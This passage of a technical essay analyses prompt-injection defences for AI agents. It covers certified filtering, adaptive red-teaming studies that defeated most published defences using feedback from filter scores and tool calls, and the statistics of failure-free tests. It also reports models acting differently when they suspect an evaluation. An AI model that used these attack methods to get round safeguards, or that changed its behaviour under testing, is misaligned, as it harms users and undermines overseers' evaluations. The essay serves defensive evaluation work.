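The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt. Such a filter blocks infinitely many prompts, so there are true sentences about them that no checker can confirm, yet no prompt gets past it. The theorem also applies to a more useful filter that accepts only 20 fixed requests, but an attacker can choose only from those 20, and the operator can examine them all.

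Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for models that accept prompts of limited length, but its proof has an additional problem. It counts the case where the sentence is false for every blocked prompt as a success, because the checker cannot confirm a false sentence. This does not establish the theorem, which requires a true sentence that the checker cannot confirm.

The claim that has spread is broader than what was proved. NIST announced in June 2026 that some prompt will always get past an AI system's guardrails, however well they are designed. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated this as an established mathematical result. No published reply seems to have addressed the gap between the claim and the proof by early December 2026.

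Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the defences when one turns up, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The long record of successful attacks justifies all three, even without the theorem.

### Erase-and-check

At least one kind of filter comes with a useful guarantee. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed it for jailbreaks in which a user adds extra tokens to a harmful request so that a classifier no longer recognises it. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows when the extra tokens are at the end:

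1. Choose d, the largest number of added tokens to defend against.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on the whole prompt.
3. Erase the last token and run the classifier again. Continue until d tokens are gone.
4. Block the prompt if the classifier flagged any of these versions.

Suppose d is 20 and the attacker adds 15 tokens to a request that the classifier would have flagged. Once the filter has erased those 15 tokens, the classifier receives exactly the original request and flags it, so the filter blocks the prompt whatever the added tokens were.

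Kumar and colleagues express the guarantee as an inequality. Let P be a harmful prompt, let α be any added text of at most d tokens, and count a flagged prompt as 1 and an unflagged one as 0. Then, averaged over any collection of harmful prompts,

`erase-and-check(P + α) ≥ is-harmful(P)`

where `is-harmful` is the ordinary classifier. In other words, adding up to d tokens cannot push the filter's detection rate below the classifier's rate on the original prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings of exactly 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the classifier deal with all of them. This is the kind of grouping that made the proof about approved recipients possible. It works here even though nobody understands the classifier, because the proof uses only the fact that the classifier gives the same answer to the same text.

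Kumar and colleagues trained a small language model, DistilBERT, as the classifier. Without the erasing procedure, an attack that added 20 tokens made it label every harmful prompt safe. With the full procedure, its guaranteed detection rate was 100% on the 120 harmful prompts in the test. When they used a larger model, Llama 2, as the classifier, the guaranteed rate was 92% on 520 prompts.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a message of 100 tokens and up to 20 added ones, the number of runs is:

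| Position of the added tokens | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

With DistilBERT, checking a prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens took about 0.3 seconds, while checking for just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions that examine only some of the possible erasures, but these provide no guarantee.

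More runs also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe message, 21 runs would flag about 2% of safe messages and 1,811 runs would flag about 84%. Real runs are far from independent because the versions share most of their text, and the measured results were much better. When the filter erased tokens only from the end, it passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the filter erased blocks from the middle. Erasing words can also change what a message means. If the security team writes "Do not send your password to anyone", one shortened version is "send your password to anyone".

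The guarantee also applies only to harmful prompts that the classifier already recognises. An attacker cannot hide one of those by adding a few tokens, but can still use a harmful prompt that the classifier would have missed anyway. The only evidence of how often it misses them is a test on a few hundred examples. An attacker who writes an email can start from any text, including one that the classifier does not flag. This procedure would be of little use with the classifiers that did little better than chance on false claims of permission.

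Kumar and colleagues do not protect against someone who makes a safe prompt look harmful, because in a jailbreak the user writes the prompt and would hardly want the filter to reject it. This creates another difficulty for indirect injection, where the text in an inbox or on a web page comes from other people, some of whom might benefit from a false alarm. For example, someone who can comment on a competitor's web page might be able to make the filter block the whole page.

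### Imperfect, unproved or useless

No filter can be perfect for an assistant that must accept some messages whose legitimacy the filter cannot determine, such as refund claims. But a filter can be perfect for a narrow job, such as accepting only valid dates.

Nobody has yet proved that any filter is adequate for an assistant that reads ordinary email. Erase-and-check shows that researchers can prove something useful about a filter, but its guarantee depends on a classifier that they have only tested. Better proofs may follow, and none of the theorems above rules out a filter that misses very few attacks on a particular model.

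None of these results shows that a filter's error rate must be high, so they don't show that filters are useless. The company in the earlier example receives 10 attacks a month. If each successful attack costs it $5,000, a filter that stops nine of them saves $45,000. If employees spend $2 worth of time on each of the 3,000 false alarms, the filter costs $6,000. It is well worth having, even though more than 99% of its alarms are false. But if attackers learn to get around it and it stops only one attack in 10, it saves $5,000, which is less than it costs. The company's decision depends on how well the filter performs against people trying to defeat it, which the company can only estimate by testing.

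## What testing against attackers who adapt has shown

Researchers test how well a defence withstands attackers by attacking it themselves, and since 2025 they have done so on a large scale.

### Static and adaptive tests

In a static test, the testers write the attacks in advance and do not change them. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the defended agent responds, revises the attack and tries again. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on seven published defences, using an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful static attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of test cases on average, and the most successful adaptive attack in 41.8%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the adaptive tests used only 40, which the researchers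 had picked as vulnerable.

A static test can also be too easy because of the goals its attacks are given. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks succeeded on 3.2% of test samples when they had a fixed goal unrelated to the user's task, and on 36.7% when the goal was a wrong answer that closely resembled the right one. The attacker had three attempts per sample in both cases, and nobody had adapted the attacks to the model.

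Adaptive testers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people know a cipher's design for it to stay secret, and an army can quickly replace a stolen key but not a whole cipher. An agent's defences are also hard to keep secret. Developers describe them in papers and product manuals, and an attacker can subscribe to the same email assistant as the victim and experiment on it in private.

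### The twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

The best-known adaptive tests are those of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The defences were of four types:

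| Type | How it works | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Checks text with a separate classifier | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

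RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are against prompt injection.

For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work. One method used the model's weights, and they tried it only on RPO. The others needed only to query the defended system. In one, an attacking model made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per example and learned from its scores. Another was an automated search in which a language model proposed attacks, received feedback and improved on the best ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario. When the target was a filter, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The team allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing power it would take.

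They ran the automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a simulated agent handles things like email, messages and travel bookings. The static figures below are for one standard attack that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive figures are the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working attack. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

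| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
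| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign is a model, so it has no row in the table. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. The team tested the remaining defences on other benchmarks, where their attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 96% to 98% of the time against RPO. They also bypassed Data Sentinel every time.

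Even with no defence, the standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so the model would have looked perfectly secure in a static test. But the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

With Gemini, the search beat three of the four filters in at least 90% of scenarios. It beat the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%, but with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Some of PIGuard's resistance may therefore come from blocking too much.

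Keeping the details of the MELON defence secret helped, but the defence still failed in most scenarios. On a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON, and in 95% with a full description of it.

### More than 500 human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote attacks for simulated AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they were not told which defence, if any, was in place. The organisers report that the participants beat every challenge.

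The team compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while in every scenario at least one person succeeded. This compares a single run of the search with hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical person attacks better than the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One of them did slightly better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse.

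A defence can fail in every scenario and still stop most attempts. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and 0.4% succeeded when it had MELON. That would be a large obstacle for an attacker who could try only once. But the benefit was not consistent, and on one setting of GPT-5 the rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. In another challenge, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so differences in who took part and how often they tried probably explain some of these figures.

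### What attackers gain from persistence

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which the attacker had even more access, with the weights of both the agent's model and any model used in the defence. The experiment tested eight defences on agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Every defence failed in more than half of the 100 test cases. One filter detected 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones with the Vicuna agent and 10% with the Llama agent.

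With no defence, the Llama agent fell for only 9% of the original attacks. The adapted attacks were therefore much stronger, and we cannot tell from a success rate above 50% whether a defence made them any less effective. Finding out requires also running an adaptive attack on the undefended agent, as Nasr and colleagues did. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence separately, whereas most products combine several.

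Commercial models have become harder to attack since then, but a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 shows that persistence still pays. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had three models attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered what had happened in earlier ones. The defender started afresh each time, like an email assistant that keeps no notes between sessions. Each model defended in 315 contests:

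| Defender | Contests lost in the first round | Contests lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues had given a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the conference abstract. The rates were still rising when the contests ended at round 15.

More attempts alone did not produce this increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, an attacker that remembered its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one with no memory won none, although both had 15 attempts. Memory also helped the defender. In another experiment, the defender lost 31.5% of contests when it could remember earlier rounds and 57.4% when it could not.

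Failure rates also differed greatly between scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 3. In another, where the attacker falsely claimed authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 and Claude in none. Adding a paragraph of instructions about which text to trust reduced failures in the false-authority scenario from 13 in 45 to none, but did not change how often the models revealed the secret. An operator therefore needs results for tasks like its own, not just overall rates. The benchmark does not carry out tool calls, so these scenarios test only what the models write.

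### Using tool calls to guide the search

An automated attacker learns slowly if its only feedback is that an attempt failed. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides more feedback by recording the agent's tool calls.

They adapted the idea from grey-box fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software. A fuzzing tool runs a program on many slightly altered inputs. If an input makes the program execute a part of its code that no earlier input had reached, the tool keeps that input and makes further variations of it. This works less well for agents, because the software around the model may run the same code whether the agent is behaving well or badly. VeriGrey therefore looks for new sequences of tool calls instead:

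1. It runs the agent on a user's task with an attack in place and records which tools the agent calls, in order.
2. If the attack achieves its goal, VeriGrey saves it as a vulnerability.
3. If the attack fails but produces a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps it for further variation. An attack gets more variations if it led the agent to use a new tool or to move between two tools in a new order.
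4. It repeats this until it runs out of time or attempts.

Suppose the email assistant normally fetches the messages and writes a summary. After one attack, it also looks up an address in the user's contacts before writing the summary. No mail has leaked, but the attack has changed what the assistant does, so it is a better starting point than an attack the assistant ignored. A tester who saw only that both attacks failed could not tell which was the better starting point.

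Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a black-box tool they had built, on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks. Each tool could run the agent up to 100 times per task. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals at least once, and the black-box tool achieved 37.7%. The gap was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.4% against 36.8%) and Qwen-3 235B (81.7% against 67.6%). VeriGrey also writes its attacks differently, so the information it gets from tool calls accounts for only part of the improvement. Without this information, its rate with GPT-4.1 fell by 11.1 percentage points, to 59.6%. This information mattered most for the hardest goals, where the rate halved from 43.3% to 21.6% without it.

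A defence can also look less effective when the tester is stronger. On about a third of the tasks, adding a filter cut the black-box tool's success rate from 41.2% to 5.2%, roughly eightfold, but cut VeriGrey's from 69.7% to 21.6%, only about threefold. When nobody was attacking, the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 85.0% to 50.4%.

VeriGrey also found weaknesses in real products. It achieved nine of 10 harmful goals against Google's programming agent, Gemini CLI, compared with six for the black-box tool. The team also collected 10 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a personal assistant. Only one worked in its original form, but after VeriGrey revised them, eight to 10 worked, depending on the model. An outside attacker usually cannot see a victim's tool calls, but the operator can, so the method is especially useful to developers who want to find weaknesses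 before attackers do.

### Defences that did well in 2026

Some newer defences have done much better in adaptive tests. He and colleagues trained one of them, RETA, to check whether each action follows from the user's task. The training used varied attacks generated by another model. When they tried six adaptive attacks on two small models, each attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and the average success rates were 2.92% for one model and 3.75% for the other.

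With 40 test cases and six attacks, those averages correspond to seven successes in 240 trials on one model and nine on the other. A real attacker could try all six attacks on the same target. If every success was on a different case, such an attacker would have succeeded in seven of the 40 cases (17.5%) on the first model and nine (22.5%) on the second. These are upper limits, because more than one attack may have succeeded on the same case, but the share of cases where at least one attack works is more relevant to a persistent attacker than the average.

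In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, both based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Each also practised against older versions of its opponent, partly so that the defender would not forget how to resist earlier attacks. The researchers then trained the defender further on examples of stronger models completing tasks safely under attack. In 1,187 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task without falling for the attack rose from 39.6% to 76.2%.

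The team also made eight attempts on each case with four attackers saved from the training, and at least one attempt succeeded against the defender in 4.97% of cases. A new attacker trained specifically against the finished defender never exceeded a success rate of 0.59%. These results are strong, but all of these attackers came from the same base model as the defender. On an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 was the attacker, the success rate was 14.1%, down from 37.4% before training. The main test attacker also succeeded in only 0.84% of cases against GPT-5.4, while the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had developed against another model succeeded against it 63.3% of the time. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that resisting CoER's attacker is not very difficult for a capable model.

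Among large commercial models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has some of the best published results. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacked it in November with 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts per scenario between them. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which at least one attempt worked:

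| Model used as the attacker | Attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash defending | Gemini 4 Argon defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90% | 34% |

Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did far worse. The strongest attacker beat each of them in 99 of the 100 scenarios.

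Argon is much harder to attack than its predecessors, but a developer who had tested it with only the three weaker attackers would have reported a success rate of zero. The 34% may overstate the danger to users, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model and often gave the attacker a harmless goal, such as recording a health reading when the user had asked for a tutoring session. A model might refuse a dangerous action in the same situation, although they point out that an attacker could combine several harmless actions into a harmful one.

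An adaptive test can also be inconclusive. *RAISED* (2026) describes a trained defence against which an automated attacker made no progress in most configurations. The attacker needed an occasional success to learn from and never got one. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness, because the attacking program may have been unsuitable.

Ordinary software can do better than a model at some narrow jobs. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while an output check written in ordinary code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes whether restrictions on an agent's actions can resist strong adaptive attacks as an open question.

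### Whether the next defence will break too

The 12 failures alone are weak evidence that the next defence will fail as well. If one defence in five were unbreakable, 12 chosen at random would still all break about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of techniques, not at random, but three of their four filters are similar classifiers built on the same kind of model, so their failures are not independent. They also left out agents that plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

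A better reason to expect failure is that developers had trained or adjusted many of the defences on collections of known attacks, and an adaptive attacker looks for something outside the collection. Researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, where simple variants of known attacks regularly broke published defences. A new defence built and tested in the same way will probably break too.

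That argument applies less to RETA and CoER, whose developers generated new attacks for training. Nasr and colleagues say that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack they searched for. The 12 failures are therefore limited evidence about these newer defences, and the main uncertainty is how they would perform against stronger and less familiar attackers.

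Many of the successful attacks on AgentDojo needed far fewer than 800 queries, so a real attacker's limited budget would not necessarily prevent them. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. In the hardest combination, GPT-5 Mini with MELON, it was 110. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded.

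A more serious limitation is the access these tests give the attacker. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually cannot see how it responded, let alone a filter's confidence score. The attacker could practise on a private copy and send only the finished attack, but this does not always work. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the same model and 11.8% on a different model. An attacker who knows which product the victim uses therefore has a considerable advantage.

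Dijkstra's remark that testing cannot show the absence of bugs applies to these defences too. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may be weak. Gemini 4 Argon resisted three attackers completely and then lost to a fourth. An adaptive test is most informative when the same attacker has already beaten other good defences.

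### Filters and unskilled attackers

Nasr and colleagues do not recommend abandoning filters, which they think can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most attackers may never study the defence. Their results against static attacks support this for some filters but not others. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 30% to zero, and Protect AI Detector halved it. PromptGuard reduced it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%, so neither would have helped much even against someone who copied a well-known attack. The two filters that helped most were also the two with which the agent could complete only 39% of its ordinary tasks.

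Unskilled attackers may also become more dangerous as the models available to them improve. In the automated tests, a language model did most of the inventing and revising of attacks, and stronger models were generally better at it. Researchers often keep their attacking programs private to prevent misuse, which gives operators some protection for now. But an operator who buys a filter to stop unskilled attackers should test it again when better models come out, because those attackers may then be able to run an adaptive attack.

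## What a test without failures says about the failure rate

A test in which every attack fails can rule out a high success rate for attacks in use, provided that the attacks in the test resemble the ones to come. The operator still does not know the actual rate, which may be above zero.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the developer's description of the model's abilities and safety tests, reports a test without failures. In July, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, Opus 5 worked in a web browser in 129 scenarios that each contained an attack, and no attack succeeded.

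### The 3/n rule

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, 129 trials would all pass about once in 800,000 tests, so a clean test is very strong evidence against a rate that high. But if p were 1%, they would all pass 27% of the time, so a clean test does not rule out 1%.

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

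`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

`p ≈ 3/n`

For 129 scenarios this gives an upper bound of about 2.3%, or one in 43. The 95% confidence describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular rate is below 2.3% also depends on what was known before the test, so it need not be 95%.

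One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. With the same safeguards, Opus 4.8, the previous model, failed in one of the 129 scenarios, so its bound is about 3.6%. The test is weak evidence that either protected system is safer than the other.

A tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. That is more than 23,000 tests of this size. Computers can run the trials, but someone has to make sure that the trials are really different from one another.

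### 129 scenarios or 1,290 attempts

The attacker made 10 attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in all. Dividing 3 by 1,290 gives a much better bound of 0.23%, but it is valid only if the attempts were independent.

Anthropic's results without safeguards suggest that the attempts were not independent. With extended reasoning switched on, about 48 attempts (3.70%) succeeded. If those successes had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 40 different scenarios, but they fell in only 11. In those 11, about four in ten attempts succeeded. Ten attempts on one scenario therefore provide much less information than one attempt on each of ten scenarios. A cautious reading of the test without failures is that, at 95% confidence, an attacker with 10 attempts would succeed in fewer than 2.3% of scenarios like these.

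The result of zero failures is also for the whole product, in a configuration called auto mode. One program, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects what each tool returns and flags text that looks like an injection. A separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The 11 failures are for the model alone, a setup nobody can buy because customers cannot turn off the probes in this product. Anthropic also chose scenarios in which the model always saw the attack, so the failure rate is per attack read, not per page visited.

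### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

`1 − (1 − p)ᵏ`

By this formula, a failure rate of 1% per attempt gives a 9.6% chance of at least one failure over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 99.3% over 500. Even a low failure rate therefore offers little protection from an attacker who can keep trying.

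Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts when the model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards. The formula predicts 86% within 10 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% within 200. The table compares this with test results from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those in the last two rows come from Anthropic's July card.

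| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

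The predictions are too high because scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed 90% of the time in two of ten scenarios and never in the other eight, the average success rate is 18%, almost the same as for Opus 4.6. But after 200 attempts at each scenario, an attacker will have beaten only 20% of them. If the success rate were 18% in every scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have beaten all ten. For a given average success rate, differences between scenarios can only reduce the share beaten within k attempts.

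With safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts was 57.1%. The rates without and with safeguards match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also used 14, a successful attack in one more scenario would have raised the rate by about seven percentage points.

The formula can also underestimate how often repeated attacks succeed, because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. In Jain and colleagues' contests, attackers that remembered their earlier attempts sometimes beat Claude Opus 4.6 in later rounds, although none had succeeded in the first. The success rate for single attempts therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for many, and the prediction can be too high or too low.

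### Which published rates are comparable

Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers, allows the fairest comparison between companies. Its attacks come from human contestants, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models. In the July version, with 28 scenarios, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 30.4% and 43.9% for two other versions of GPT-5.6.

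Comparing these figures between models requires some care. Anthropic notes that its own models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. It also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because contestants had designed some of the attacks against that model.

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results from a larger version of the test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had 9.2%, the best result for another company's model. Opus 5 had 4.8%, more than twice its July figure of 2.0%. Because the scenarios and attacks had changed, Fable 5.1's 1.0% is comparable with Opus 5's 4.8% but not with the July figure.

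Rates from different kinds of test are even harder to compare. Google's 34% for Gemini 4 Argon comes from a test that allowed 320 adaptive attempts, so comparing it with Fable 5.1's 1.0% does not show which model is more secure.

The success rate per attempt can be low even when an attacker who tries many times succeeds at least once in most scenarios. In a coding test in the September card, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without the probes, 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

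### How an attacker breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule treats the trials as a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. This is reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker chooses the situation. Suppose that 10 out of every million possible emails would make an assistant leak data. A tester who tries 10,000 random emails will probably see no failures and conclude, correctly, that fewer than 0.03% of emails would cause a leak. But an attacker who finds one such email can send it to every user of the assistant.

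The sample can also be out of date. Anthropic says its September browser test reused attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. With auto mode on, Fable 5.1 passed all 110 scenarios, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 2.7%. But that bound applies to attacks of that kind and is weak evidence about attacks developed against Fable 5.1 itself.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that a test commissioned by Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode in 72 scenarios with ten runs each. The blogger then reached success rates of 60% to 80% in a small sample. The two results are compatible. By the 3/n rule, the commissioned test ruled out failure in more than about 4% of scenarios like its own, and the blogger's attack was outside that sample.

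Gray Swan's coding test produced a similar reversal on a larger scale. The company trained a stronger automated attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 without the probes, compared with 2.68% for the earlier attacker. Anthropic considers the new test far more permissive than real conditions, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the scenarios used in the test. Even so, a bound calculated from the weaker attacker's results would not have held for the stronger one.

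The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and replaced it in November, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). After such a change, an operator has to start counting clean trials again, or find some other reason to think the new system is at least as good. Changes around the model matter too. In July, the weaker coding attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. The rate rose to 2.68% in September, probably because a safeguard against hacking was by then passing 57% of the requests in that test to Opus 4.8, which is less resistant.

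Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suspicion does not always change what a model does, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an attempt to measure when it does. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge working from the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

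Both measurements come from alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour that no outsider has prompted. The measurements do not show how often a model suspects that it is in a prompt injection test, or what it does then. A suspicious model might be more careful than usual, which would make the measured failure rate too low, or it might go along with an attack because it thinks the harm is not real, which would make the rate too high.

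### What engineers of aircraft and reactors already knew

Long before language models, engineers studied how much failure-free testing is needed to support a low failure rate, in software that had no adversary. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems that should fail less than once in a billion hours, a common target for the most critical functions of an airliner. By the 3/n rule, supporting that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such rates, and that statistical models of how software improves as engineers remove bugs could not make up for the lack of testing.

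Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are clean too is

`(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)`

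If m equals n, this is about one half, so a clean test gives only an even chance of no failures in the same number of future attacks. The company whose assistants receive 10 attacks a month would meet 129 attacks in about 13 months. On this reasoning, if real attacks resembled those in the test, a clean test of 129 scenarios would give it about a 50% chance of getting through those months without a successful attack.

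An assessor with stronger prior evidence can do better, but few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

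For example, let θ be the assessor's probability that the system has no faults at all. If it does have faults, let y be the chance that it passes n trials anyway. Once it has passed n trials, the chance that it passes another n is

`(θ + (1 − θ)y²) / (θ + (1 − θ)y)`

The assessor does not know y, so the method uses the value that gives the smallest result. If θ is 50%, the worst value of y is about 0.41 and the chance is still 83%. If θ is 5%, the chance falls to 37%, which is lower than Littlewood and Strigini's one half because the method uses the worst value of y.

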